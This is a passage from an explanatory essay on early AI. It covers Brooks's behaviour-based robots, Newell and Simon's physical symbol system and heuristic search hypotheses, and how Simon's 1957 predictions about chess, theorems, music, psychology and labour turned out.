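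He used the monkey and bananas puzzle, which GPS had solved, to argue against a separate vision module. A program for this puzzle receives a description of the boxes, the bananas and what is above what. That description would be useless for deciding whether the bananas were rotten. No single description suits every task, so a vision system needs information about the robot's goal to work properly. A modular design could meet this objection by having the planner specify what the vision system should look for, but the modules would then be less separate than common sense suggests.

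Brooks divided his robots into layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced some behaviour by itself. His first robot, Allen, had three:

| Layer | What it did |
|---|---|
| Avoid | Treated each sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, stronger at close range, and moved in the combined direction |
| Wander | Chose a random heading every ten seconds or so and added it to the pushes |
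| Explore | Picked a distant place and replaced the random heading with a direction towards it |

A higher layer could override signals in a lower one, but the lower layer kept working, so Allen still avoided people while heading for a distant corner. Shakey's vision programs, by contrast, could not make the robot do anything without the other parts.

Another robot, Herbert, went into offices and took empty soda cans from desks. Its behaviours did not send messages to each other. The can finder drove the robot until its arm was in front of a can. The arm's programs detected that the wheels had stopped and began to search, and the hand closed when something broke a beam between its fingers. Herbert also took a can if a person put one in its hand. A six-legged robot, Genghis, walked over rough ground without a central model of where its legs were.

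These machines showed that useful, apparently goal-directed behaviour does not require a world model made of sentences. Brooks also argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that could move and see well, and comparatively little time to get from there to writing and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once movement and vision are in place. This is weak evidence, because the time something took to evolve is a poor measure of how hard it is to build. Brooks mentioned another explanation, that the invention of symbols sped everything up, but thought the poor performance of symbol-based mobile robots counted against it.

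None of the robots Brooks described solved a puzzle like the monkey and bananas, held a conversation or drew a conclusion from a general fact. He had ruled out typed input as ungrounded, so nobody could tell Herbert to leave the cans in one office where they were. The Advice Taker was meant for that kind of instruction. A robot also can't rely on its sensors for things that are out of sight or have not happened yet. Brooks's later robot Toto needed a map to return to places it had visited. The map was a network of active behaviours rather than a list of sentences, but each behaviour stood for a landmark that the robot could not currently sense.

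Brooks thought it unfair to dismiss his approach for what it could not yet do, since nobody complains that a medical program can't climb mountains. This is a fair defence of the robots as research, but it supports less well his larger claim to have found the foundation of intelligence. He admitted that both sides had only "vague hopes" of generalising their results. He did not yet know how to get more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate, or how to automate building them.

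In *Intelligence without Robots*, his 1993 reply to Brooks, Oren Etzioni objected that the argument did not require robots. He proposed operating systems and databases as real environments in which researchers could study complete agents. Experiments there would be cheaper and would avoid many of the problems of perception and movement that he considered peripheral. Brooks has continued to argue for embodied intelligence, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes his recent remark that the term "Embodied AI" is "having its moment in the sun".

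Brooks called the two approaches "somewhat complementary", but he left open whether to combine them. Many robot designers did combine them in the 1990s, with quick reactions at the bottom and a planner on top. Shakey's door routine and planner had already been arranged in roughly this way. Kuipers and colleagues count the Remote Agent, a program that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, among Shakey's layered successors.

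## What does the physical symbol system hypothesis claim?

Brooks offered his physical grounding hypothesis as an alternative to the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Newell and Simon had presented in their 1975 lecture. Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the cell doctrine in biology, the germ theory of disease and plate tectonics, and described all four as laws of qualitative structure. Such laws are short and contain hardly any numbers, but a biologist who accepts the cell doctrine knows what to look for in an unfamiliar organism.

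The lecture gives the definitions in about a page. Newell's *Physical symbol systems* (1980) gives a much longer account. According to UCSD's *Reading guide*, he had delivered the paper in 1979 at the first meeting of the Cognitive Science Society.

### Symbols, expressions and processes

A symbol is a physical pattern that can be part of an expression. An expression is a physical arrangement of symbols, such as one next to another. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores expressions and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy them. "Physical" means that engineers could build such a system out of ordinary parts, and that the definition is not restricted to the symbols people use.

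A machine could do all this with meaningless marks, so Newell and Simon added two notions. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or act in ways that depend on the object. *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (Augusto, 2021) quotes Newell's later definition, in which X designates Y relative to a process P if P's behaviour depends on Y when P takes X as input. Y can be another expression, a process or something in the outside world.

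Augusto gives the example of a shopper in the stationery section who remembers that she needs a can of tomatoes. The word "tomatoes" gives her access to what she knows about tomatoes, which is stored separately from the word.

A system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system carries out that process, as a computer does when it runs a stored program. This differs from the everyday sense of "interpret", which is to work out what something means.

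A short program in Lisp, McCarthy's list-processing language, shows both relations. The results are on the right:

```
1  (setq shopping (list 'milk 'eggs))     (milk eggs)
2  (push 'bread shopping)                 (bread milk eggs)
3  (setq job (list 'length 'shopping))    (length shopping)
4  (eval job)                             3
5  (setf (first job) 'reverse)            job is now (reverse shopping)
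6  (eval job)                             (eggs milk bread)
```

Line 1 creates an expression and makes the symbol `shopping` designate it. Line 2 adds an item. Line 3 builds another expression, `(length shopping)`, and stores it without interpreting it, so for now it is just a list of two symbols, like the shopping list. In line 4 the system interprets the expression by counting the items in the shopping list. Line 5 treats the stored expression as data and replaces one of its symbols, so when the system runs it as a program again in line 6, it reverses the shopping list instead of counting its items.

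The symbol `milk` occurs in an expression but gives this system no access to any milk. Newell's 1980 account allows the system to add a connection. An expression designates an object if it depends on that object when the system creates it and a later process acts according to the expression. A refrigerator that wrote `milk` on the list whenever the carton was empty would meet this requirement. Critics such as John Searle and Stevan Harnad doubted that connections of this kind are enough for meaning.

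### Five further conditions

Newell and Simon also listed five requirements, which they had space to mention only briefly. The Lisp system that runs the program meets them as follows:

| Condition | In the Lisp system |
|---|---|
| A symbol may designate any expression at all | `shopping` could equally designate a chess position. What `(length shopping)` designates is not arbitrary, because it depends on the parts and their order |
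| Some expression designates each process the machine can carry out | `length` and `reverse` are names of processes, and a programmer can write any combination of processes as a list |
| Processes exist to create any expression and to change any expression in any way | `list` creates expressions, and `setf` and `push` change them |
| Expressions last until something changes or deletes them | The list from line 1 is still there in line 6, except for the change in line 2 |
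| The number of expressions is practically unlimited | Only the size of the memory limits it |

The conditions apply to the whole system rather than to the six lines. Newell and Simon wrote that their definition resembles all general-purpose computers, and most closely resembles Lisp, if the language is regarded as a machine. In a 1980 passage that Port reprints in *`Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*, Newell complained that his colleagues treated Lisp as a mere tool, although it was "a close approximation to a pure symbol system".

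A simple pocket calculator does not meet the definition of a physical symbol system. It stores numerals and has processes that change them, but its user cannot store an expression for "multiply by three" and have the machine alter it and then carry it out. The definition therefore excludes many machines that handle symbols in the ordinary sense.

It is harder to show that people are physical symbol systems, though Newell and Simon believed they are and their hypothesis requires it. The definition requires expressions to last until something deletes them, but people forget. No one has shown that the brain has an expression for each of its processes, including the ones that recognise a face. A defender can treat forgetting as a hardware limit, like the limited memory of a real computer. But each such allowance makes the definition a weaker constraint on how a mind must be built.

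### Necessary and sufficient

Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ..." They explained each of its terms.

Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that any system that shows general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. This covers people and any intelligent machine, animal or alien.

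Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that anyone with a large enough physical symbol system could organise it further to show general intelligence. Size alone would not make a system intelligent, since the Lisp system above would still be a shopping-list program with a million times as much memory. According to the hypothesis, some set of expressions containing the right knowledge and programs would make that larger system intelligent. Newell and Simon did not specify how large the system must be or how to organise it.

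"General intelligent action" means action of the same scope as human action. A system capable of it can adapt its behaviour to its goals and to the demands of any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. The standard concerns behaviour, so the hypothesis leaves open whether such a system would be conscious.

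The claims of sufficiency and necessity need different evidence. A single generally intelligent program would establish sufficiency, because other symbol systems with enough memory could imitate the one that ran it, though perhaps too slowly to be useful. No number of failed programs would refute sufficiency, since a later one might succeed. A single generally intelligent system that is not a symbol system would refute necessity, but no number of generally intelligent symbol systems would prove it.

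Newell and Simon's comparison of their hypothesis with the germ theory is a little generous. They pointed out that the germ theory is still important, although many diseases have other causes, because doctors learned from it to look for a certain kind of cause. But their own hypothesis covers any intelligent system, which leaves no room for exceptions.

### More than saying that a computer can compute

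In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that can carry out any computation if given the right description. Many people have argued from this that a computer could be intelligent. If the brain obeys physical laws and a computer can calculate what those laws imply, a large enough computer could imitate a brain.

Newell and Simon accepted Turing's argument that a universal computer could be intelligent, but thought their hypothesis went far beyond it because it is about how an intelligent system is built. A computer, which is a symbol system, can simulate a hurricane, which isn't one, by calculating the air pressure at millions of points. Similarly, a computer might simulate a brain neuron by neuron even if the brain itself stored no expressions and interpreted none. In that case Turing's argument would still hold, but the necessity half of the hypothesis would be false.

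Newell and Simon make the same distinction in their history of the idea. Whitehead and Russell's generation had turned logic into a game with meaningless tokens, and Turing's machine could play such games automatically. It could also imitate another machine from a description, which they counted as half of interpretation, but its data were just strings of marks. Engineers supplied the other half in the 1940s by storing programs in the same memory as data. By their account, symbols that designate came only with list processing in 1956, twenty years after researchers understood universality.

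The extra claim concerns how a system is organised rather than what it can compute, since a Turing machine and Lisp can each imitate the other. For that reason, nobody could settle the claim by proving a theorem, and Newell and Simon insisted that it was an empirical question.

### The heuristic search hypothesis

The lecture contains a second law, the heuristic search hypothesis, because being a symbol system does not explain how a system solves problems. According to this law, symbol systems represent solutions as expressions and solve problems by search, generating expressions and changing them step by step until one is a solution.

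Newell and Simon discussed a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*: if you don't know what you are looking for, how will you recognise it when you find it? They answered that having a problem means having a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. For example, a chess player can recognise checkmate without knowing how to force it.

The quality of the generator makes a great difference. To solve 5X + 3 = 2X + 12, a program could try one number after another. It could also compare the equation with the form "X = a number" and remove what does not belong:

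| Equation | Unwanted part | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 5X + 3 = 2X + 12 | 2X on the right | Subtract 2X from both sides |
| 3X + 3 = 12 | 3 on the left | Subtract 3 from both sides |
| 3X = 9 | The multiplier 3 | Divide both sides by 3 |
| X = 3 | None | Stop |

This is means-ends analysis on a task that suits it perfectly. Every step leads towards the solution, so the search tree has one branch. Newell and Simon concluded that a system shows intelligence by using information about the problem to choose what to do next and so avoid search, and that the amount of search it does is not a measure of its intelligence. If solutions were scattered at random, no system could do better than another except by luck.

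Newell and Simon gave chess as evidence. Some programs of the time examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred. Researchers estimated that a master recognises about 50,000 patterns on the board, each of which can suggest a move.

Sometimes changing the problem space removes the search altogether. One example is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, where the problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take far too long. But the missing squares have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Newell and Simon suggested that the solver may still be searching, but among representations of the problem rather than arrangements of dominoes. They admitted that researchers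 knew very little about how that would work.

The two hypotheses can fail separately. An intelligent system might store an enormous number of expressions and nearly always retrieve a ready-made answer. It could be a physical symbol system, as the first hypothesis requires, but search would explain little of what it did. If someone discovered a generally intelligent system with no symbols in it, that would refute the first hypothesis but not the second, which is only about how symbol systems solve problems.

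Newell and Simon's account of search also assumes that a system has too little computing power for the problems it faces. They set aside imaginary machines that could explore every branch of a growing tree at once, and argued that a system with limited power can be treated as doing one thing at a time. This simplification is convenient for a computer of 1975 but doubtful for the brain. Elsewhere in the lecture, they suggested that people's superiority in perception comes partly from parallel processing in the eye and ear.

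A weakness of the hypothesis is that it counts even solving an equation without a wrong step as search. By that standard, it is hard to think of a symbol system that solves a problem in several steps without searching. It is more useful to claim only that, where its knowledge runs out, a system has to try alternatives and needs heuristics to limit their number.

### The evidence in 1976

Newell and Simon offered three kinds of evidence for the physical symbol system hypothesis. They did not try to review the evidence in detail because they were using the hypothesis to show that computer science is an empirical subject.

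For sufficiency, they pointed to programs. Researchers had chosen tasks that seem to need intelligence and had written scores of programs, perhaps hundreds, that could do them to some degree. Chess programs had progressed from making legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. "If there are limits beyond which the hypothesis will not carry us," they wrote, they had not yet appeared. Their own assessment of how well heuristic search programs performed was quite sober:

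| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Expert | Arthur Samuel's draughts program; DENDRAL, which works out the structure of molecules from laboratory data; some programs for scheduling |
| Competent amateur | Chess, some kinds of theorem proving, many games and puzzles |
| Well below people | Recognising visual scenes, understanding speech, moving a robot through real space |

This was strong evidence that symbol systems can do particular things that people had thought required intelligence. Extending the claim to general intelligence was an extrapolation, because each program did one job in a problem space that people had supplied. Separate programs for separate tasks do not show that one system could do them all, let alone handle a task nobody had prepared it for. Researchers tried to close that gap with GPS and its successors, but had limited success. The evidence also lacked a comparison group,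 since researchers ran all their programs on digital computers. Every success therefore counted in favour of symbol systems, whatever had made the program work.

To support the claim that intelligence requires a symbol system, Newell and Simon cited research on human thinking. Psychologists had built symbol-manipulating models of problem solving, concept learning and long-term memory, and such models had come to dominate those areas. As in the thinking-aloud studies, the evidence was much stronger for deliberate thought than for perception or language. Even a close match between a model and a person shows only that a symbol system could produce the behaviour, since a brain that worked in some other way might take the same steps. The claim also covers all intelligent systems, but psychologists had studied only part of human thinking.

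The third kind of evidence was the lack of a specific competitor. Newell and Simon considered behaviourism, which explains behaviour by learned responses to stimuli, and Gestalt psychology, which emphasises how people perceive a problem as a whole. They objected that nobody had shown how the mechanisms of either could produce intelligent behaviour on complex tasks, and that neither theory was as precise as a program. Both objections were fair, but the lack of a competitor is weak evidence because someone may think of one later. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons, simple learning networks from the late 1950s, were already an early candidate. They were precise enough to run on a machine, though in 1976 they could do far less than the symbolic programs. Connectionism became a serious competitor within about ten years.

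Newell and Simon added that the rival theories were so vague that one could easily translate them into information-processing terms and absorb them into the hypothesis. They meant this as a criticism of the rivals, but if the hypothesis can absorb them this easily, it may not exclude much.

### What counts as a symbol?

Refuting necessity requires an intelligent system that is not a symbol system, and a defender can always reply that the system has symbols after all. A similar exchange took place in the early 1990s. Supporters of "situated action", a loose group of views close to the approach behind Brooks's robots, held that symbolic models could not explain how people and robots deal with a changing world in real time. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, replied that the systems these supporters admired were thoroughly symbolic.

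Vera and Simon defined symbols broadly. A symbol is a pattern that designates something and that a system can compare with other patterns and classify as the same or different. It need not be a word, and the person need not be conscious of it. Seeing a cat may create an internal symbol for the animal, which may trigger a symbol for the act of petting it. On this account, even a reaction without planning is symbolic. Vera and Simon remarked that this sequence closely matches the behaviourists' stimulus and response.

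Vera and Simon also counted ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van along roads, as a symbol system. It took in a small camera image and produced a pattern of activity across a row of output units, each representing a steering direction. Dean Pomerleau had trained it on examples of a person driving. In *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) objected that Vera and Simon had forced the network into an "already bulging symbolist tent" and had "burst the seams" of the hypothesis.

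They argued that the hypothesis becomes trivial if every signal is a symbol. Any digital computer is universal and can imitate whatever can be put into digital form, so anyone who believes the mind is physical will then accept sufficiency from the start. Newell and Simon had meant to go beyond this argument, which came from Turing. Necessity becomes just as easy to accept, because every animal with a nervous system has signals.

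Vera and Simon answer that a symbol must designate something. Electrical noise in a wire is a signal, but it gives the system no access to anything. ALVINN's output pattern designates a direction, because the van turns according to it. This requirement separates symbols from mere signals, but only narrowly. The position of a thermostat's switch depends on room temperature and controls the heating, so it also comes close to qualifying as a symbol.

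The 1976 definition is much stricter. While ALVINN drives, each image replaces the last, so its patterns do not persist until something deletes them. It has no expressions for its own processes that it could store, alter and carry out, and it cannot build expressions without limit. It therefore fails most of the five conditions, whether or not its patterns are called symbols. Vera and Simon's short account of symbol systems left most of those conditions out. But they did not need ALVINN to be a symbol system to defend the hypothesis, which is about general intelligence. A network that can only steer is not a counterexample to it.

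Clancey (1993), in a reply also titled *Situated Action*, made a different objection. He thought it a category error to suppose that structures in the brain are the same kind of thing as the symbols people write and speak. Newell had already written in 1980 that his notion of a symbol was internal to his theory, and that it was a further hypothesis that this notion included the symbols people use every day. By 1989 he was more cautious about the claim of necessity. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, called it "a matter of contention" how far, and in what sense, every architecture for a mind must be symbolic.

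The hypothesis is testable if its defenders keep to the strict definition, but it could then well be false, perhaps even about people. Under the broad definition, it is hard to refute because it has little content.

Nils Nilsson, who had helped build Shakey, took a position between these in *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis: Status and Prospects* (2007). He accepted that some intelligent systems need non-symbolic processes, but thought that these supplement symbols rather than replace them. He knew of no system capable of reasoning, understanding language or making complex plans that was best understood as using non-symbolic processes alone. This changes the question from whether a system contains symbols to which description explains it best, which researchers can at least investigate case by case. Nilsson was judging the systems of 2007, before large language models, which are a much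 harder case for both sides.

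## What did these ideas lead people to predict, and what came of it?

In November 1957, when work on GPS had only just begun, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years in a banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Newell had written the talk together, and it appeared as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They were more cautious when they stated the physical symbol system hypothesis in 1975, and gave no date for intelligent machines.

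### Four predictions for 1967

Operations researchers use mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. Simon told them that their methods suited problems with numerical goals and a known procedure for reaching them, but that most of an executive's important decisions are not like that. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy "is searching for words, not numbers". Simon thought programs guided by heuristics could handle these problems too. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his predictions and the evidence he offered for them.

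| Within ten years | What Simon could point to in 1957 |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing | Several computers knew the rudiments of chess, and one played draughts fairly well |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | The Logic Theorist |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint, and a "competent judge" had told Simon the result was interesting |
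| Most theories in psychology will take the form of programs, or of qualitative statements about programs | The Logic Theorist, which the group was also using to predict how people solve problems |

Simon based his ten-year limit on the speed of the research and on the successful programs of this kind, which he warned his listeners were "still very few". He did not estimate how far a program that knows the rudiments of chess is from a champion. The distance seemed short partly because researchers expected one success to carry over to the next. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of past AI forecasts, quotes a later history, according to which the young researchers of the time believed that certain principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and that they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else.

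Simon's own arithmetic gave a reason to doubt that a computer would be chess champion by 1967. With about 32 legal moves per position, a computer a thousand times as fast can look only two moves further ahead. Faster machines alone would not be enough. The programs also needed much better heuristics, and nobody could say when someone would find them.

The talk had little lasting effect on operations research, its audience's profession. Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, quotes Simon's 1987 remark that AI and operations research diverged after about 1960.

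### Chess, thirty years late

In Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, one chess player recalls laughing when he heard the prediction. He had read about the RAND chess program behind it, and says he knew too much about chess to believe the prediction. He was right that it would not come true on time. In 1967 the best-known program, Mac Hack, by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, entered amateur tournaments and played like an ordinary club member.

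By the mid-1970s chess programs could search far more positions, and some researchers hoped that speed alone would be enough. In their 1976 lecture, Newell and Simon granted that nothing in the theory of chess ruled this out. But they wrote that modest results from searching large trees had made brute force "a much less promising direction" than it had once seemed. They counted this among the important findings of chess research.

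In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. It could examine about 200 million positions a second. It still needed a way to cut down the tree of possible moves, because at that speed, playing through the 10^24 lines of Simon's 1955 estimate would take about 160 million years.

The main saving comes from alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now examining a second move. If it finds that the opponent has a reply that wins a rook, it can drop the second move without examining other replies. It still reaches the same answer as a full search to that depth. If the program examines the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 2 × B^(D/2) final positions instead of B^D. For sixteen moves that is about two trillion positions, which would take Deep Blue about three hours. In the minutes available for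 each move, Deep Blue usually looked about twelve moves ahead, and further where one side had few choices.

The chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon described in 1958 already used a simple form of this pruning. Deep Blue also evaluated positions using thousands of features that its makers had chosen and tuned with help from grandmasters. "Brute force" is therefore a loose description, but the 1976 judgement was still wrong about where the next twenty years of progress would come from.

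Later events support Newell and Simon better. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, beat one of the best conventional chess programs while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions a second. Knowledge replaced much of the search, as Newell and Simon had said it did for grandmasters, although AlphaZero's knowledge was in a neural network and nobody had written it down.

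### A theorem, after 59 years

No computer had proved an important new theorem by November 1967. The closest any came in the next several decades was in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP solved an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. EQP worked by rewriting equations and took about eight days. The problem mattered to specialists but was minor within mathematics as a whole.

In 2026 there was no longer any doubt that computers could do original mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model.

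Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is too high by about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error at that point must be less than 550, and a similar limit applies to every larger number.

Alpöge published no conventional paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Instead, he released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They reported that dozens of volunteers had compiled the code, that two independent tools had confirmed that the code's final theorem was the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and that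 several proof checkers by different programmers had accepted the proof.

Simon had said that a computer would "discover and prove" the theorem, but Riemann had already proposed this one, and Alpöge guided the search. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The October results fit Simon's wording better because the model needed so little guidance, though people had chosen those problems too. Whichever result is counted, the prediction came true 59 years after its deadline.

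### Music and psychology

Simon's prediction that critics would find aesthetic value in a computer's music by 1967 is the hardest to score. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson programmed the ILLIAC to generate notes at random and keep those that obeyed the rules of counterpoint. The string quartet they produced this way is famous as the first of its kind, but critics did not admire it as the prediction required, and no other program's music met that standard by 1967. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces in the style of Bach and took the one by David Cope's program for the real Bach. Listeners now often fail to tell AI songs from human ones. But these results test how well programs imitate human music, not whether critics value what they compose. Simon did not say which critics had to be persuaded or how many, so people can reasonably disagree by decades about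 when his prediction was met.

Simon and Newell could help make the prediction for psychology come true. In the summer of 1958 they directed an institute at RAND, funded by the Ford Foundation, to train researchers in simulating thought on the JOHNNIAC computer (Newell and Simon, *Simulation of Cognitive Processes*). From about 1961 they had a grant for such work from the National Institute of Mental Health, open to everyone in Carnegie's psychology department who studied cognition. Simon recalled in a letter that most of the younger psychologists they approached "did not become believers" (quoted in Gigerenzer and Goldstein, *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*).

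Gigerenzer and Goldstein attribute psychologists' slowness to accept the idea of the mind as a computer partly to the machines themselves. In 1965–66, the computer at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies ran for 83 hours in an average week, and staff spent 56 of those hours on debugging and maintenance. By 1969 the centre had still not used it to simulate thinking. Psychologists accepted the idea in the late 1970s, when they began to have their own computers. Simon agreed with this account.

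Programs and mathematical models are now ordinary tools in the study of memory, perception and choice. But most theories about personality, relationships or mental illness are still written in words and don't describe programs, so the prediction that most psychological theories would be programs or descriptions of programs has not come true.

### Any work a man can do

Simon's most famous forecast was that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980.

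In the surrounding passage, Simon expected the jobs people kept to depend on comparative advantage. If machines are scarce and do bookkeeping ten times as fast as a person but dig only twice as fast, it is more productive to use them for bookkeeping and leave the digging to people. Simon thought people would keep jobs in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some work on unfamiliar problems and some face-to-face work. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have meant machines with general human ability. But comparative advantage only explains why people would still have jobs. Simon did not qualify the sentence about what machines could do, and by 1985 it was plainly false.

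One current measure of the claim is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It has 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

| Date | Best score |
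|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The November figure, for Claude Fable 5.2, comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Part of the July gain came from how the testers ran the model. They let it spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for its rivals, and had a second program criticise its drafts and send them back for correction.

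The index leaves out physical work and most of the other work Simon expected people to keep doing. It also covers separate projects, not whole jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the group's standard for an employee. Simon's forecast is still unfulfilled more than forty years after its deadline, but the gap on remote work has narrowed very quickly in the last year.

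### Names, money and the press

The words researchers used for their programs encouraged people to expect too much. Simon told his 1957 audience that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print that it was irresponsible to apply such terms to machines without carefully defining them. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon and Newell replied that the terms meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

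Drew McDermott, himself an AI researcher, made a similar complaint in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He wrote that if a programmer calls a routine UNDERSTAND, both the programmer and the readers may assume that it understands something. He suggested naming it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that it understood anything. He thought the name "General Problem Solver" had caused "a lot of needless excitement" and proposed "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

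The name "General Problem Solver" is a clumsy but fair description of means-ends analysis. The word "General" also had a technical justification, but a reader who saw only the name would not have known how much people had to supply for each task.

Competition for grants probably did more to inflate expectations than military money, which is often blamed. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1982 that when money was scarce researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The military's own forecasts could be sober. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who soon afterwards ran computing research at the Advanced Research Projects Agency, cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much thinking of military importance by themselves until 1980.

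Journalists also exaggerated. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The same article described the robot Shakey hurrying from office to office, but one of Shakey's builders said the reporter never saw a demonstration because the team was changing computers.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

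In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a report on AI by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. Lighthill saw value in automating particular industrial tasks and in using computers to study the brain. He was scathing about the work meant to connect the two, such as general-purpose robots, and said that no part of the field had produced the impact its researchers had promised.

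Lighthill named the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the disappointment. As a program's store of facts grows, the number of ways to combine them grows far faster, so a method that works on a toy problem can fail on a real one. He thought the successful programs worked because people had built detailed knowledge of the subject into them.

The council printed replies alongside the report. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that basic research into intelligence was worth doing for its own sake, and Donald Michie, who led the robot project at Edinburgh, defended the field's record. In a review the following year, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main scientific activity, the study of problem solving independently of both its applications and the brain.

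These replies answered Lighthill's classification well, but they dealt less well with his point about the combinatorial explosion. Researchers had known about the explosion from the start and had turned to heuristics in response. Lighthill claimed that heuristics had not overcome it in general. His view was close to that of Newell, who had written in 1966 that an investigator had found the problem space behind every success so far.

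The British government ended support for AI at all but two universities, and American military funding fell at about the same time. Accounts differ on how deep the slump was. Muehlhauser notes that Nilsson, looking back, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because applications continued to attract funding.

### How common was the early optimism?

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and analysed them in 2012. More than a third gave a date roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts disagreed widely, and Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

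The sample is a poor guide to what early researchers thought. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from a related collection and found that only five came from the first AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close group of futurists who met in the 1990s, and 23 were answers to one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012. Most early AI papers did not include dated predictions, and people who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

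Muehlhauser concluded that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real but that later writers often exaggerate it. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that the computers of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than people. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

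The earliest survey dates from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected machines to show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | 42% |

By 2022, only the last group, who expected nothing before then, had not been proved wrong. They were the largest of the three groups, though the survey was late enough that some of them may have learned from the disappointments of the 1960s.

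### What a missed date shows

A forecast such as Simon's combines a theory with guesses about computer speed, funding and how many ideas are still missing. If the prediction hasn't come true by its date, the theory or any of the guesses may be wrong. The more firmly the theory implied the date, the more the failed prediction counts against it.

Suppose someone thinks a theory is as likely to be right as wrong. If a computer has an 80 per cent chance of becoming chess champion within ten years if the theory is right, and a 10 per cent chance if it is wrong, then a failure to do so should reduce their confidence in the theory from 50 per cent to 18. If the chances are instead 20 per cent if the theory is right and 5 per cent if it is wrong, their confidence should fall only to 46 per cent. The 1957 prediction is closer to the second case, because nothing in the theory of heuristic search implied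 that it would take ten years rather than forty.

Repeated failures are stronger evidence than a single one. Ten misses like the one in the second case would lower confidence to 15 per cent if they were independent, but they rarely are, because one missing idea can delay progress in chess, theorem proving and vision together. The long failure to extend general search to large problems is still evidence against the belief that a few general methods, with little knowledge, were nearly enough. It is much weaker evidence against the physical symbol system hypothesis, which allows a system as much knowledge as it needs.

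A prediction can also come true for reasons that don't support the theory behind it. Simon was right that a computer would beat the world chess champion, but the computer won by examining millions of times more positions than a grandmaster does. The 1976 remark about brute force is a better test of the theory than any of the predicted dates, because Newell and Simon based it on what they had learned about search.

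## What replaced general search when it proved too weak?

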